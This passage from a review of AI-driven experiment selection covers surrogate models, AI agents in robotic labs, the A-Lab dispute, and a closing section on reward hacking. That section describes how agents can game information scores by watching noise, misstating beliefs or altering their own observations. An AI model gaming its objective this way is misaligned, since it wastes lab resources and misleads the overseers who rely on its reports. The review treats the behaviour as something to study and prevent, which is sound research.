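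*V*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₘ [*μ*ₘ(*x*) − *μ̄*(*x*)]²

Here *w*ₘ is the weight of equation *m*, *μ*ₘ(*x*) is the rate it predicts, and *μ̄*(*x*) is the weighted average prediction. Suppose two equations with equal weight predict rates of 2 and 6 at one setting, and 3.0 and 3.2 at another. *V* is 4 at the first setting and 0.01 at the second, so the program ranks the first setting higher.

This score is a fast substitute for EIG. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large everywhere, the information an experiment gives about which equation is right cannot exceed ½ log₂(1 + *V*/noise²), so more disagreement raises this limit. In ChemBench the noise grows with the rate, so the ranking by *V* can differ from the ranking by EIG.

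After each measurement, the code refits the equations. If even the best one fits poorly, it sends the language model the data and the remaining errors and requests six new equations. In one simulated reaction, this happened at the sixth and fifteenth measurements, and the second request produced an equation that sharply reduced the prediction error. The code keeps at most 24 equations, and cuts them to six when one has most of the weight and fits well.

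After 25 measurements, MDA found a sufficiently accurate equation in 78.4 per cent of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that combines a language model with an equation-search program, did so in 15.8 per cent. When Murphy gave a language model the raw measurements and asked it to predict new outcomes directly, its predictions were much less accurate than MDA's.

Two further comparisons test the proposed equations and the method of choosing experiments separately. With 15 measurements, adding the language model's equations to the nine standard ones raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points. In a smaller test on 12 reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement reduced the prediction error to about a third of the error from choosing them at random.

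One result suggests that how informative an experiment is depends on the model learning from it. The language model that predicted outcomes directly did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those MDA chose. MDA picks experiments that distinguish between its equations, which may not be the most useful examples for a predictor that doesn't use equations.

### BoxingGym, in 2025 and since

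The case for fitted models looked weaker in 2025. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simulated environments in which an agent can run up to ten experiments, such as measuring the lengths of dugongs (a sea mammal) at different ages or counting infections at different times in an epidemic. Each environment is a known probabilistic program, so the benchmark can compute the expected information gain of the agent's choice. The agent's regret is how far this falls short of the best of 100 random experiments. The benchmark also measures how well the agent predicts new outcomes, and whether its written explanation helps a second model, which has seen no data, predict them.

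GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models, but all of them struggled. They often predicted better when the prompt left out what the experiment was about. In some cases this was because a model that was told the subject made a strong assumption from background knowledge and did not revise it. Qwen-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested Box's Apprentice, an agent that writes a statistical model of the data and fits it. It did not consistently beat the plain language model, partly because it favoured overly simple forms such as straight lines. *SlowLab* (2026) cites another 2025 study, by Gupta and colleagues, in which language models searching for gene perturbations and molecules barely responded to experimental feedback and did worse than classical methods.

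Later systems do better. Murphy ran MDA and his own version of Box's Apprentice on seven of the ten environments, using Claude Opus 4.7 for both. On the five that need no hidden variables, MDA predicted at least as well as the Apprentice, and its error on the epidemic was smaller by orders of magnitude. Both agents almost perfectly predicted people's choices between immediate and delayed rewards. In 2025, GPT-4o's errors in that environment had grown with more experiments.

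Choosing experiments carefully did not help in the remaining two environments. In one, the task is to predict which of six students will answer which of six questions correctly, and both agents got worse as they collected more data. Eight observations, each a single right or wrong answer, were too few to support anything more elaborate than a constant guess. In the other, the agent looks for hidden signal sources, and experiments chosen for disagreement worked no better than random ones.

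Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, report the lowest final prediction error on BoxingGym and three other benchmarks, against direct prompting, Box's Apprentice and other agents, all using Claude Opus 5.5. Their system also fits equations that a language model proposes, but it estimates EIG itself, as the sum of two parts:

EIG(*x*) = information about which equation is right + information about the constants within it

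A drug may slow an enzyme either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Adding a large amount of that molecule helps identify the mechanism, because the equations for the two mechanisms then predict different rates. Other experiments mainly help estimate the constants in those equations. Yuh and colleagues found that counting what an experiment reveals about both the mechanism and the constants worked better than counting either alone.

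Murphy had tried something similar in the search for signal sources and got results worse than random. His program added up the variance of the predictions, which becomes enormous next to a supposed source, so it kept measuring there. EIG grows only with the logarithm of that variance, which may be why Yuh and colleagues had more success.

### Direct choice in physical laboratories

Simulations leave out pipetting errors and drifting instruments. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, compared Bayesian optimisation with direct choice on a real robot. The robot mixed water with red, yellow and blue food colouring to match a target measurement of how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had one campaign of 48 mixtures for each of three targets.

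The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and could write and run Python code. Its prompt labelled the quantities *x* and *y*, so the agent could not use prior knowledge about colour.

| Target | First match, Bayesian optimisation | First match, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixture 21 | Mixture 10 |
| 2 | Mixture 34 | Mixture 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | Mixture 11 |

Part of the agent's lead comes from how the campaigns began. The optimiser started with 12 random mixtures. The agent started with five of its own choosing, first equal parts of every liquid and then each liquid alone. Counting only the mixtures after these openings, the optimiser needed 9 and 22 to reach the first two targets, and the agent needed 5 and 18. A gap of four mixtures on each target is weak evidence with a single run per method. The third target is better evidence for the agent, since the optimiser chose 36 mixtures and never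 matched the agent.

The agent may have beaten the optimiser by choosing a better model of the dyes as well as better experiments. The optimiser used Gaussian processes with default settings throughout. The agent fitted straight lines and several kinds of saturating curve, and switched models when one failed. It had software for Bayesian optimisation but never used it. Qin and colleagues report that the language model cost $20.83 for all three campaigns. The agent took about as long as the optimiser to make its choices.

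Language models have also chosen experiments directly on a far larger scale. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes the campaign of 36,000 reactions, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, a method that runs the cell's protein-making machinery in a controlled mixture. People picked the objective and the test protein, a jellyfish protein that is easy to measure because it glows green. GPT-5 chose the mixtures in San Francisco, and robots made them in Boston. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round, which took about an hour per cycle.

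After two months, the cost of the protein was about 40 per cent below an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. That reduction reflects the whole setup, including the reagents and the capacity to run some 600 tests a day. Measuring the value of GPT-5's choices alone would require giving another optimiser the same reagents and number of tests.

One faulty set of designs reached the laboratory before anyone caught it. When the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, the model included so many that the recipe required a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume than GPT-5 had specified. The fix was sensible, but it meant that the technicians decided the final design. A simple rule rejecting negative volumes would have returned that decision to the model or to the scientists in charge.

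### Do these agents choose in order to learn?

An agent can run thousands of varied experiments without estimating what it would learn from them, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that most language-model agents work this way. While an agent runs, its language model is a fixed function from input text to probabilities for the next word. Developers can vary the model's inputs and outputs by retrieving more documents, raising the randomness, or drawing many answers and keeping the best, but these techniques do not direct the agent towards the experiment that would teach it most.

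Amayuelas and colleagues call a system "curious" only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep the improvement after the text that produced it is gone. A fifth condition, choosing what to investigate, applies only to open-ended research.

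A language model can be said to learn during a campaign, because its predictions improve as results accumulate in its context. But better predictions don't by themselves make the agent choose informative actions, and the improvement is lost once those results are no longer in the context.

MDA meets all four conditions. It predicts outcomes, refits after every result and picks experiments for disagreement. Its equations and data sit outside the language model, so clearing the model's context would lose nothing. BED-LLM clearly meets the first three. It carries surviving hypotheses from turn to turn, but needs the full history of answers to generate and check new hypotheses. In both systems, people set the question. The paper lists other exceptions, including AutoDiscovery, which rewards its search for finding results that change a language model's beliefs.

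So the argument holds for one kind of agent, not for language models in general. The fixed weights also matter less than the paper's opening suggests, because a Gaussian process uses an equally fixed rule to turn data into predictions, and laboratories still learn from it. The difference between the designs is whether expected learning affects the choice of experiment.

When an agent chooses experiments directly, it is hard to establish that it chooses them in order to learn. The colour-mixing agent began with equal parts and then tried each liquid alone, which looks like a deliberate attempt to learn how the system responds. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering an agent actions that serve its task equally well to see whether it prefers the more informative one, then switching off the signal for information to see whether the preference disappears. The second step is not possible with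 an agent that reasons in text, because it has no separate signal to switch off. BoxingGym's regret score avoids this problem by measuring how informative the chosen experiments are, regardless of what produced them. By that measure, choosing to learn is a matter of degree, and some models do it better than others.

### What an overseer can inspect

The designs also leave different records for the person responsible for the laboratory.

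| Design | What an overseer can inspect | What an overseer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | The prompt, the stated reasons, any code the agent ran | The instructions |
| Elicited probabilities | The hypotheses, the candidate experiments, the probability of each outcome, the EIG scores | Any hypothesis, candidate or probability |
| Fitted models | The equations, their constants and weights, their errors on past data, the disagreement scores | Any equation or assumption about its constants |

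The reasons an agent gives for a direct choice can still be useful. In the campaign for the first colour target, the agent got its best result at mixture 20. It had concluded that the remaining error was noise, and it spent much of the rest of the campaign repeating nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading. Someone reading its notes could have stopped the campaign at that point and saved about two hours of robot time. But the notes include no scores for the experiments the agent passed over, so a reader cannot recompute the choice.

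With elicited probabilities, a reviewer can recompute the ranking and see which number determined it. A biologist who thinks a positive result is unlikely under a hypothesis can correct that probability and check whether a different experiment then ranks first. The reviewer can't examine how the probability was derived, because the language model produces it directly.

Fitted models allow the most checking, because anyone can refit an equation without the language model and compare its predictions with the data. The weights add up to 100 per cent over the equations in the pool, so an equation with a weight of 95 per cent is far ahead of the others in the pool, but all of them may be wrong. MDA can also discard an equation that later data would have favoured. An overseer who wants to question the choice of experiment therefore needs to see the discarded equations as well as the current ones.

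## Wrong models and miscalibrated uncertainty

Every equation in an agent's pool can be wrong, and so can every probability that a language model supplies. Such errors do more damage when the agent also chooses the experiments. A scientist who analyses a finished data set with a bad model may misinterpret it, but the data were not chosen using that model and can still reveal that it is bad. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that an agent relies on the same model both to design the experiment and to interpret the result.

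A model is misspecified when none of its settings matches the real process. More data can remove uncertainty about which setting is best, but it can't make any setting match that process.

### An overrated test

In the earlier example, the laboratory gives hypothesis *h*1 a probability of 0.8 and *h*2 a probability of 0.2. In the agent's model, test A is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the true rate is only 60 per cent, perhaps because a reagent has degraded. The model has the correct rate for another test, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

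| | Test A in the agent's model | Test A in reality | The 80 per cent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.36 bits | 0.02 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Probability of *h*1 after a positive result | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probability of *h*1 after a negative result | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The agent runs test A, which is actually worth about a tenth as much as the test it passes over, and then overreacts to the results. If *h*1 is true and the agent runs A ten times, there is a 17 per cent chance of at least six negatives, and the agent would then give *h*1 a probability below 5 per cent. After six negatives and four positives, the correct probability of *h*1 is 64 per cent.

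*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) defines a score that measures this damage, the expected generalised information gain. It is the average change in the log-probability that the agent gives to the true hypothesis, weighted by how often each outcome really occurs instead of how often the agent predicts it. Unlike EIG, this score can be negative. For test A it is −0.32 bits, so on average the agent would be better off running no test.

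The agent's own records would not show the loss. After a positive result, its calculated uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.18 bits, so an overseer who tracked the campaign by that number would think it was progressing well.

### Active learning bias

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to such a campaign in the long run. Active learning bias is the extra prediction error of a model that learns from experiments chosen for their information, compared with the lowest error the same model could achieve over the conditions people care about.

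Their illustration uses a process whose average outcome is *x*² and a model that allows only straight lines through the origin, *βx*, with *x* between 0 and 1. A measurement at *x* = 1 gives the most information about the slope *β*, so a program that maximises EIG measures there every time. The average outcome at that point is 1, so its estimate of *β* approaches 1. The line that best fits the whole range has *β* = 0.75. Averaged over the range, the squared error is 0.033 for the program's line, nearly three times the 0.0125 for the best line. Because further experiments are also at *x* = 1, they reduce the program's uncertainty about the slope without improving its predictions.

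Measuring only at *x* = 1 does harm here because the program's model is wrong about how the value at that point relates to the values at other points. With the correct model, *βx*², the program would still measure only at *x* = 1, but it would then predict every other point well.

In simulations, Sloman and colleagues generated data from a quadratic curve and fitted a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic. Only the straight line was misspecified, since a cubic becomes a quadratic when the coefficient on its cubic term is zero. The bias depended on misspecification and grew as the model moved further from the truth, but it was milder when the model assumed noisier measurements. The same pattern held for a nonlinear model in a simulated experiment on people's preferences.

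Assuming extra noise is therefore a simple precaution, but it slows learning. A program that underestimates an instrument's precision learns less from each result than it could.

In the regression case, with a linear model and a fixed noise level, the most informative settings do not depend on the results. The program picks the same experiments whether its model is right or wrong, so a reviewer cannot detect a wrong model from the list of settings alone.

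### The edges of the search space

Gaussian processes assume much less about the shape of a response, but they have a boundary bias. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, attribute it to the position of the measurements. Each measurement lowers the uncertainty around it, but a setting at the edge of the range can have measured neighbours on only one side, so its uncertainty tends to stay higher than that of a setting in the middle.

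Suppose the variance before any measurement is 1, neighbouring settings have a correlation of 0.6, and settings twice as far apart have a correlation of 0.36. If measurements are exact, one measured neighbour, as at an edge, lowers the variance to 0.64, and one on each side lowers it to 0.47. A program that always measures where it is most uncertain will therefore favour the edges, even if its measurements so far are evenly spaced.

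Measuring at an edge is usually an inefficient way to map the whole response, because the result improves predictions on only one side. The usual score depends on the uncertainty at the measured setting, not on how much the result would improve predictions elsewhere. The problem grows with the number of variables. Settings within 5 per cent of a limit of any variable make up 19 per cent of a two-variable space and 47 per cent of a six-variable one. The edges may also be where temperature, pressure and concentration are highest, so the bias can push a laboratory towards its harshest conditions for no scientific reason.

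Jarl and colleagues ran their tests on sixteen mathematical functions and two real data sets, with 200 rounds of selection each. When measurements were few, choosing the most uncertain setting every time could do worse than a plan fixed in advance. Their correction, the geometric equaliser, estimates how uncertain each position would typically be if measurements were evenly spread, then scales down the score of any position that is typically more uncertain than the centre. In the example above, an edge setting would keep about three-quarters of its score. The correction consistently improved the reconstructed response, and it adds little computation because a program can calculate it before the campaign. It suits mapping better than optimisation, where the best recipe may be at an edge.

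The paper also points out that the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the laboratory has measured but not on what it found, as long as the assumption about how similar neighbouring settings are stays fixed. The laboratory could then write down the whole sequence of "adaptive" experiments before the first result, and a surprising measurement would not prompt the program to measure there again. In tests on a sphere, which has no edges, refitting the similarity assumption after every round changed little. To address the problem, Jarl and colleagues direct more measurements to regions where the predicted response changes quickly. They keep some measurements everywhere else, since a region may look flat only because nobody has measured it.

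### New devices, new chemicals

A surrogate's error bars can be accurate on the kind of data it learned from but misleading on the experiments the laboratory plans to run. In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) examined surrogates for microfluidic devices, which make tiny droplets in fine channels. One surrogate learned to predict droplet diameter from a table of 868 experiments. On randomly held-out rows of that table, its average error was 5.3 per cent, and 91 per cent of the results fell inside its 90 per cent ranges. On 64 experiments from other publications, its error was 11.0 per cent, and only 55 per cent of the results fell inside those ranges.

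If the errors were bell-shaped and centred on the predictions, coverage of 55 per cent would mean the true spread was about 2.2 times the stated one. A program using those ranges would underestimate what it could learn from the new conditions. This underestimate may not change the order of the candidates when all of them are on the new device, but it would matter when the program chooses between the old device and the new one, or decides whether to stop measuring.

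Measuring in the new conditions can correct the surrogate, and the number of measurements needed depends on what has changed. Zhang replayed six public data sets, treating each held-out group as a new laboratory, device or chemical. Up to 20 measurements from the new setting brought the surrogate's error to within 1.25 times its earlier level in 90 per cent of cases with a new laboratory, but in only 40 per cent of those with a new device. For new chemicals the figure was 94 per cent, but it fell to 27 per cent under a stricter reading of Zhang's protocol, so the higher figure is not robust. No statistic that Zhang could compute before measuring in the new setting could certify individual predictions.

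### Fifteen surrogates and a contrary result

These findings suggest that laboratories should look for surrogates with well-calibrated uncertainties, but *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that suggests otherwise. The paper compared fifteen surrogates on nine search problems, in which a program could use both an approximate source of data and an accurate one that required more resources. Four surrogates were Gaussian processes, and the other eleven were neural networks trained on the approximate data and then corrected using the accurate data.

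The measure of success was regret, the gap between the best candidate found and the best one available. Larger calibration errors correlated with smaller regrets on all nine problems, the opposite of what would be expected if calibration helped. The correlations ranged from −0.88 in a search among porous crystals called covalent organic frameworks to −0.08 in a search among materials for organic solar cells. On the molecular problems, the well-calibrated Gaussian processes were the worst optimisers. In the porous crystal search, the standard Gaussian process ended with a regret of 6.55, compared with 0.41 for the best neural network.

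This is good evidence that a search can succeed with poor error bars. A program looking for the best candidate mainly needs to rank the top candidates correctly, and the neural networks did that better. Poor predictions held back the standard Gaussian process. When Lee and colleagues made it ignore its uncertainty and pick the best predicted candidate, its regret on the porous crystals rose only from 6.60 to 6.71.

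The correlations are much weaker evidence on whether calibration matters when a program uses the error bars to choose experiments. In the main comparison, the neural networks chose experiments by predicted value alone, so their error bars had no influence. The study also measured calibration on the data that was easier to obtain, not on the harder-to-obtain results that decided success. And it replayed fixed lists of candidates whose outcomes were already known.

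Lee and colleagues also ran the neural networks with their uncertainty estimates guiding the search. On the porous crystals, one network's regret rose from 0.88 to 6.13. On two other chemistry problems, all eleven networks did better with Thompson sampling than with greedy choice. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the response at random and picks the best candidate under it. Uncertainty can evidently help or harm a search, depending on the problem and on how the program uses it.

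When a laboratory wants to learn, wrong uncertainties matter more, because EIG is calculated from them and nothing else in the ranking can correct the error. Safety depends on the uncertainties even more. Suppose a reaction has a predicted peak of 80 °C and must stay below 100 °C. With an uncertainty of 5 degrees, the chance of crossing the limit is about 0.003 per cent. With the same prediction and an uncertainty of 10 degrees, it is 2.3 per cent, some 700 times higher. Overconfidence also weakens oversight wherever low confidence triggers human review.

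### Building doubt into the score

Several groups have changed the score itself to allow for a wrong model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a game against an opponent called nature. The experimenter commits to a way of choosing experiments. Nature then picks, within a set distance of the experimenter's model, the real process that makes those experiments least informative. The experimenter looks for the way of choosing that yields the most information in this worst case.

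The solution also changes how the program learns from a result. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the outcome. The robust rule first raises that second probability to a power *α* between 0 and 1:

new probability of *θ* ∝ *p*(*θ*) × *p*(*y* | *θ*, *x*)^*α*

At *α* = 1 this is Bayes' rule. As *α* falls, each result counts for less. A positive result on test A multiplies the odds on *h*1 by 9 under Bayes' rule. With *α* at 0.5 it multiplies them by 3, and the probability of *h*1 rises to 0.92 instead of 0.97. An *α* of about 0.18 would give the correct value of 0.86.

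This caution also weakens the results of tests that deserve trust, because the same *α* applies to them. With *α* at 0.18, a positive result on the 80 per cent test would raise the probability of *h*1 only to 0.84, when the evidence supports 0.94. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that as *α* approaches zero, the robust information gain of every experiment also approaches zero. Someone has to choose *α* before seeing any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues describe this as a modelling choice much like the choice of prior.

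General distrust would not correct the agent's choice here. The agent models the 80 per cent test as a noisier copy of test A, so A scores higher at any *α* above zero. Enough doubt about test A in particular would correct the choice. An agent that gave even odds to A being right 90 or 60 per cent of the time would score A at 0.12 bits and run the 80 per cent test instead. The two tests tie when the agent gives a one in three chance to A being right only 60 per cent of the time. A technician who knows that a reagent is old can therefore do more to correct the choice than a cautious setting applied to every test.

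Barlas and colleagues propose another approach, which they call the Gibbs expected information gain. They replace the probability of each outcome with a loss function, which penalizes disagreement between the model and the data, both when choosing experiments and when learning from them. Their main version gives less weight to results far from what the model predicts. In one example, a program had to locate two hidden sources by measuring signal strength at different points. When some readings were corrupted, the standard method failed to find both sources, while the Gibbs version explored more widely and found them. Across their tests, the new method could match the standard one when the model was right and tended to beat it when the model was wrong.

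The method guards against outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are common in laboratories, but its weighting could hide a more basic error in the model. Under one suggested setting, a result three standard deviations from the prediction gets about a third of the weight of a result that matches the prediction. That is sensible if the instrument misfired, but if the model is wrong about the chemistry, the program is discounting evidence of the error. An overseer of such a system should ask to see the results with the lowest weights.

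Catanach and Das propose a score for finding model errors instead of tolerating them. The score, expected discriminatory information, measures how well an experiment would distinguish the current model from a named alternative. In the running example, the alternative is that test A is right only 60 per cent of the time. If that is true, a single run of A provides on average 0.11 bits of evidence for it over the 90 per cent model. Two runs on the same question provide 0.40 bits, because an unreliable test often gives conflicting results. A score that counted only information about *h*1 and *h*2 would miss this benefit of repetition.

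However, someone has to name the alternative. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible models or checking how the score changes when the current model is altered slightly. Neither approach will reveal an error that is far from the current model and that nobody has thought of.

### Controls and held-out checks

Simple controls, such as running the same test twice, need fewer assumptions. If test A were right 90 per cent of the time, two independent runs would agree 82 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, they would agree 52 per cent of the time. A laboratory that assumed 90 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 60 would expect about 16 agreements in 20 pairs and see about ten. This check takes 40 runs that a program maximising EIG might have used elsewhere, and it detects only inconsistency, so a test that gives the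 same wrong answer every time would pass.

Random experiments can catch errors that repeats miss. In the straight-line example, suppose one experiment in five is at a random setting instead of at *x* = 1. The fitted slope barely changes, from 1 to 0.98, because most of the data still comes from *x* = 1. But at *x* = 0.5, the model predicts 0.49 while the average measurement is 0.25. The random experiments are more useful for testing the model than for training it, so it makes sense to score its predictions on them separately.

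Controls can also test the selection rule. Zhang tested rules for choosing the first measurements in a new setting against shuffled outcomes, which break the link between settings and results. An advantage that remains after shuffling cannot come from having learned that link. None of the rules that chose without outcome data passed this control. One change to the loop, proposing candidates from the start and updating the surrogate after every measurement, did hold up. It came within 10 per cent of a target in 2.80 measurements on average, compared with 3.31 for the reference method.

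*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (Bi, Pinilla and Zhu, 2026) presents OPAL, a procedure for deciding whether a laboratory should replace its fixed plan with a learned rule. OPAL freezes the rule, applies it to data not used in development, and keeps the fixed plan unless the rule meets every criterion set beforehand.

One test used Cell Painting, which stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes and photographs them to show what a compound does. The task was to choose which of 11,265 compounds to image in two more wells each. The rule with the highest measured value selected 96 per cent of them, which required 21,630 extra wells. A sparser rule selected 595 compounds, which required 1,190 extra wells, and passed six of the seven criteria. The seventh required confidence that no more than 35 per cent of the selected compounds were unnecessary.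 The estimate was 34.6 per cent, but the upper confidence bound was 38.0 per cent, so the sparser rule did not replace the fixed plan.

The check's drawbacks are that it rejected a rule that might well have been good enough and that it needs a large set of outcomes the developers have not seen. But caution was reasonable, because among compounds with a measured outcome, the correlation between the predicted and actual benefit of extra imaging was only 0.09. In two other archives, one rule called for measuring everything and another for measuring nothing. None of the three archives yielded a selective rule that the laboratory could justify using to save measurements.

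### The A-Lab: a dispute over what a laboratory had made

The dispute over the A-Lab in Berkeley was about how its results were interpreted. The laboratory mixes powders, heats them and measures how the product scatters X-rays, which gives a diffraction pattern that depends on how the atoms in the crystal are arranged. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets, using 355 recipes.

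For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature. If none of these gave a product that was more than half target, an active-learning program called ARROWS3 took over:

1. It tried the same powders at a temperature 300 °C lower, to see which intermediate compounds formed on the way.
2. It recorded which pairs of compounds had reacted.
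3. It proposed new powders that should avoid intermediates with little energy left to drive the final step.

For one calcium iron phosphate, the original intermediates left a driving force of 8 millielectronvolts per atom to form the target. A new route left 77, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. ARROWS3 also skipped recipes that led to intermediates it had seen before, which could shrink the search by up to 80 per cent.

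The savings depend on identifying the compounds correctly. A wrong identification enters the database of reactions, where it can rule out recipes that nobody has tried. In the A-Lab, a neural network identified the compounds in each diffraction pattern. A second program then checked the identifications by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one.

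Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns. They counted 36 products as claimed full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36. Some products had more than one error.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
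| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error comes from misspecification. In many real crystals, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, but the database that supplied the A-Lab's targets could represent only crystals in which every atom has its own place. A prediction could therefore describe a "new" ordered compound when the furnace would produce a known disordered one. For example, one target contained lead, tin and antimony, and its predicted pattern was almost identical to that of a known compound. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's sample as that compound plus tin oxide.

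"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that automated Rietveld analysis was not yet reliable. However, the data had to be reconstructed from published graphs, and the paper does not present its own fits as final.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant "novel" as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray data alone. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected article, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a success rate of 63 per cent (36 of 57 targets),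 down from 71 per cent.

The 36 upheld successes are not the same as the 36 products in the critique, and the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the laboratory had made the new, ordered compound it predicted. In the corrected article, a synthesis is successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that definition, many of the critics' objections about atomic order count against the claim of discovery but not against the synthesis. The teams still disagree about the quality of some fits. The reanalysis has the advantage of using the original data, but it is not independent, as the critique is.

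The manual reanalysis came too late to affect any choice of experiment, so ARROWS3 had only the automated readings during the 17 days. According to the corrected article, these readings were generally reliable about a sample's main component but might not conclusively identify the other components of a mixture. That is a weakness for a program that reasons about intermediates, which may be minor components.

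Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The lab is also installing a furnace system that will track each synthesis as it happens, so researchers can observe intermediate reactions instead of inferring them from the product.

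## How an agent can score information without learning anything useful

An agent with a wrong model misjudges how much it will learn from an experiment. Even with a sound model, the score can reward something other than useful learning. An agent can score well by watching random noise, learning facts that nobody needs, misstating the beliefs that go into its score, or altering its own observations. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. It requires no intention to cheat, because a search for high scores will find these methods if they are available.

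### Random outcomes and the noisy TV

Many software agents learn by reinforcement, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. When rewards are rare, developers often add a bonus for curiosity. The simplest bonus is the agent's prediction error, so the agent gets more when it predicts badly. This works as long as practice makes every outcome predictable. But if the agent finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it can keep getting the bonus forever by watching. This is called the noisy-TV problem. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

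Expected squared prediction error is made up of noise, bias from a misspecified model, and variance. More data would reduce only the variance, so a curious agent should choose experiments where variance is high, but it observes only the total error.

Suppose a laboratory can take measurements at two settings. Repeated results scatter by 1 unit at the steady setting and by 10 units at the noisy one. The program estimates the average result at each setting using only the measurements taken there.

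| Measurements at each setting | Score for the next measurement | Steady setting | Noisy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Expected squared prediction error | 1.25 | 125 |
| 4 | Variance of the estimated average | 0.25 | 25 |
| 4 | EIG about the average | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 100 | Expected squared prediction error | 1.01 | 101 |
| 100 | Variance of the estimated average | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | EIG about the average | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |

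A program that follows prediction error never leaves the noisy setting. One that follows the variance eventually leaves, but it needs 400 measurements at the noisy setting to bring the variance as low as four do at the steady one. EIG treats the settings alike because its second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the true average were known.

That protection depends on an accurate estimate of the scatter. A program that correctly put the variance at 25 but assumed a scatter of 1 everywhere would give the noisy setting 2.35 bits instead of 0.16. Programs that estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks can make this mistake, since networks fitted to a few noisy results disagree partly because of the noise.

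To address this, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network to predict the noise as well as the outcome, and calculated the bonus by subtracting the predicted noise from the squared error. In small simulated mazes where the agent's own actions could trigger random observations, an agent with this bonus explored widely, while one with the ordinary bonus explored little. However, the agent is still drawn to the noisy setting early on, because with four measurements at each setting, the remaining bonus is 25 for the noisy setting and 0.25 for the steady one.

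Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead:

reward = expected log error before the model's last update − log error after it

One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its last update. The agent earns nothing in the long run for observing random static, because the predictions stop improving. The logarithm also keeps the scale of the noise from affecting the reward. In the example, a fifth measurement would reduce the expected squared error by 4 per cent at either setting, so the agent would earn the same reward for both.

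Hou and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits, where one kind of image always led to the same next image and a second kind led to a random one. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the second kind as it fell. A third method, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones, gave the second kind more reward throughout.

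In another test, the agent drove a simulated car and could also choose an action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows the share of the car's possible states that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without the noisy action | With the noisy action | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between networks | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
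| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least with learning progress, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. In the noisy version, learning progress's lead over disagreement was small compared with its variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, an agent using learning progress visited an average of 1,348 across the quiet and noisy versions, 95 more than with the next best method.

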